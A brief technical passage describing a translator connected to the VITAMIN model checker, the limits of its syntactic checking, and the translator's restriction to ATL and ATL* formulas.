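The team has connected the translator to VITAMIN, which rejects any formula that breaks the rules of the language. VITAMIN cannot detect when a well-formed formula has the wrong meaning, so it will correctly verify a property the user did not intend. The translator covers only ATL and ATL*, so it has no formula for "the robber knows how to open the safe".
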